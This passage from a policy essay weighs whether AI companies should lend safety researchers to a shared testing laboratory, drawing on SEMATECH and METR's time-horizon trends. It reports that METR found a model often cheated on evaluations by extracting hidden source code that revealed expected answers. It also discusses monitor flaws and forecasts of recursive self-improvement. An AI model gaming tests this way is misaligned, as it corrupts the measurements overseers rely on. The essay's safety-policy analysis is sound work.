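The trend may not last, but at four months per doubling, the length of tasks the best models can do would double six times during a two-year assignment, a 64-fold increase. With a slightly faster doubling, every 3.6 months, the increase would be roughly 100-fold. At that rate, if the best models could do 20-hour tasks when an assignee left, they would be doing tasks of about 2,000 hours when she returned, which is about a year of full-time work for a person.

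An assignee's knowledge wouldn't lose value in proportion to the hundredfold increase in task length, but some of it would date very quickly. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimated its time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. A researcher who had spent two years learning to run those tasks would have returned to their company with a test that no longer worked on the newest model.

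Her knowledge of how to design a test might last longer. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Newsroom America contrasts this weakness in judgment with the models' fast progress on tasks that a computer can check. Test design relies heavily on tacit knowledge, which assignees are best at carrying. If models get better at it, however, the companies will have less need to borrow people for it.

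A rough calculation can show how the length of an assignee's stay affects its value. Suppose she learns nothing useful until her new colleagues trust her, then learns at a steady rate, and what she learns loses half its value every six months. The last two columns give the value of what she brings home, in months of fresh learning.

| Length of stay | Growth in time horizon, if it doubles every 3.6 months | Value if trust takes 3 months | Value if trust takes 6 months |
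|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3-fold | 2.5 | 0 |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 18 months | 32-fold | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| 24 months | 102-fold | 7.9 | 7.6 |

In this model, if trust takes only three months to build, a second year adds much less than the first, and the 12-month stay is the best of the four per month away from home. If trust takes six months, the 12-month and 18-month stays tie for best. If knowledge took two years to lose half its value instead, 18 months would be slightly better than 12 or 24 when trust takes three months, and 24 months would be best when it takes six. These assumptions are only illustrative, and nobody measured how long trust took to build at SEMATECH.

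METR produced its Anthropic assessment in 11 weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and about 15 interviews, which shows that outsiders can learn a lot quickly. Engineers from rival companies would probably need longer, because METR and Anthropic already knew each other from METR's reviews of several Anthropic risk reports over the previous year, and Anthropic had no reason to fear METR as a competitor.

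If an assignee's knowledge does lose half its value in about six months, a stay of about a year looks more sensible than six weeks or two years. Sending a second person a month or two before the first one leaves could also help, because the first could introduce her to the people who had been most willing to talk. Assignees could also send cleared results home every month, so that their company could learn about a newly discovered flaw in a monitor before they returned.

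Even a year may be too long if development speeds up further. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of building better AI, less than a year away. If that happened, the first assignees might return to companies where AI systems did most of the safety research. A company that took the forecast seriously would want its best safety people working on its own models now, and would prefer written incident reports to a laboratory that took six months to open.

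### Whether to try it

Companies would gain most from a scheme like this in areas where safety research lacks shared methods. Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardized safety claims that outsiders could easily check. SEMATECH's members had a similar problem with machines until they agreed on common ways to test them. People who have built safety tests for different models would probably learn more by working on a test together than by reading each other's reports. Because they would return as employees, they could also change their company's tests, which an outside assessor can't do.

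AI companies may be able to get much of the benefit without placing staff in rival companies. The tests of 2025 needed only API access and a willingness to publish. Companies could also exchange test software and incident reports through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, and let METR look for common weaknesses. SEMATECH's written fab designs and improved machines reached its members without much help from assignees. Borrowed staff would have to add enough to justify their own companies' loss of scarce researchers.

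A joint laboratory could make the companies less careful. SEMATECH's members may have saved money by cutting duplicated research, but duplication is more valuable in safety, because two teams that test the same model separately may notice different problems. A company that cut its own testing staff because the laboratory had a good monitor would also have fewer people able to tell when that monitor stopped working. Membership should require each company to maintain its own safety team.

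Assignees might also help their own companies build more powerful models sooner. A researcher who sees how a competitor's model handles long tasks might work out how the competitor trained it. For a chipmaker, such a leak was a commercial loss, but in AI it would also harm the public if faster development is itself dangerous. This risk is a strong reason to keep assignees out of competitors' offices, but a weaker reason to oppose a separate laboratory that studies only released models.

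A small trial at a neutral laboratory seems worth trying, but sending safety staff to work inside competitors does not. Five companies could each lend two people for a year to work on three projects: finding flaws in monitors, designing tests that are hard to game, and analyzing incidents. The laboratory would need some permanent staff to run its computers and keep its records, but MCC's trouble transferring results suggests it should not rely mainly on them. The laboratory should also stay separate from METR and the other assessors, who would find it harder to criticize companies whose employees worked beside them.

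The companies could easily afford ten people, though public money might help keep the laboratory independent. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic hopes to have a plan for government support of embedded evaluators ready by mid-December 2026. The plan would cover both funding and access, and officials who read it could also consider a joint laboratory.

Companies would also have to decide in advance what they could keep secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A similar delay would make sense for flaws in monitors, but it should have a fixed limit so that a company couldn't postpone embarrassing news indefinitely.

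Three months after its assignees return, each company should record which of the laboratory's tools its teams are using, including tools from projects to which it sent no one. A trial with five companies and three projects would give only 15 cases, far too few to settle whether sending assignees makes a company more likely to use a tool. But if most of the tools went unused, even by companies whose staff had helped build them, there would be little reason to lend anyone for a second year.
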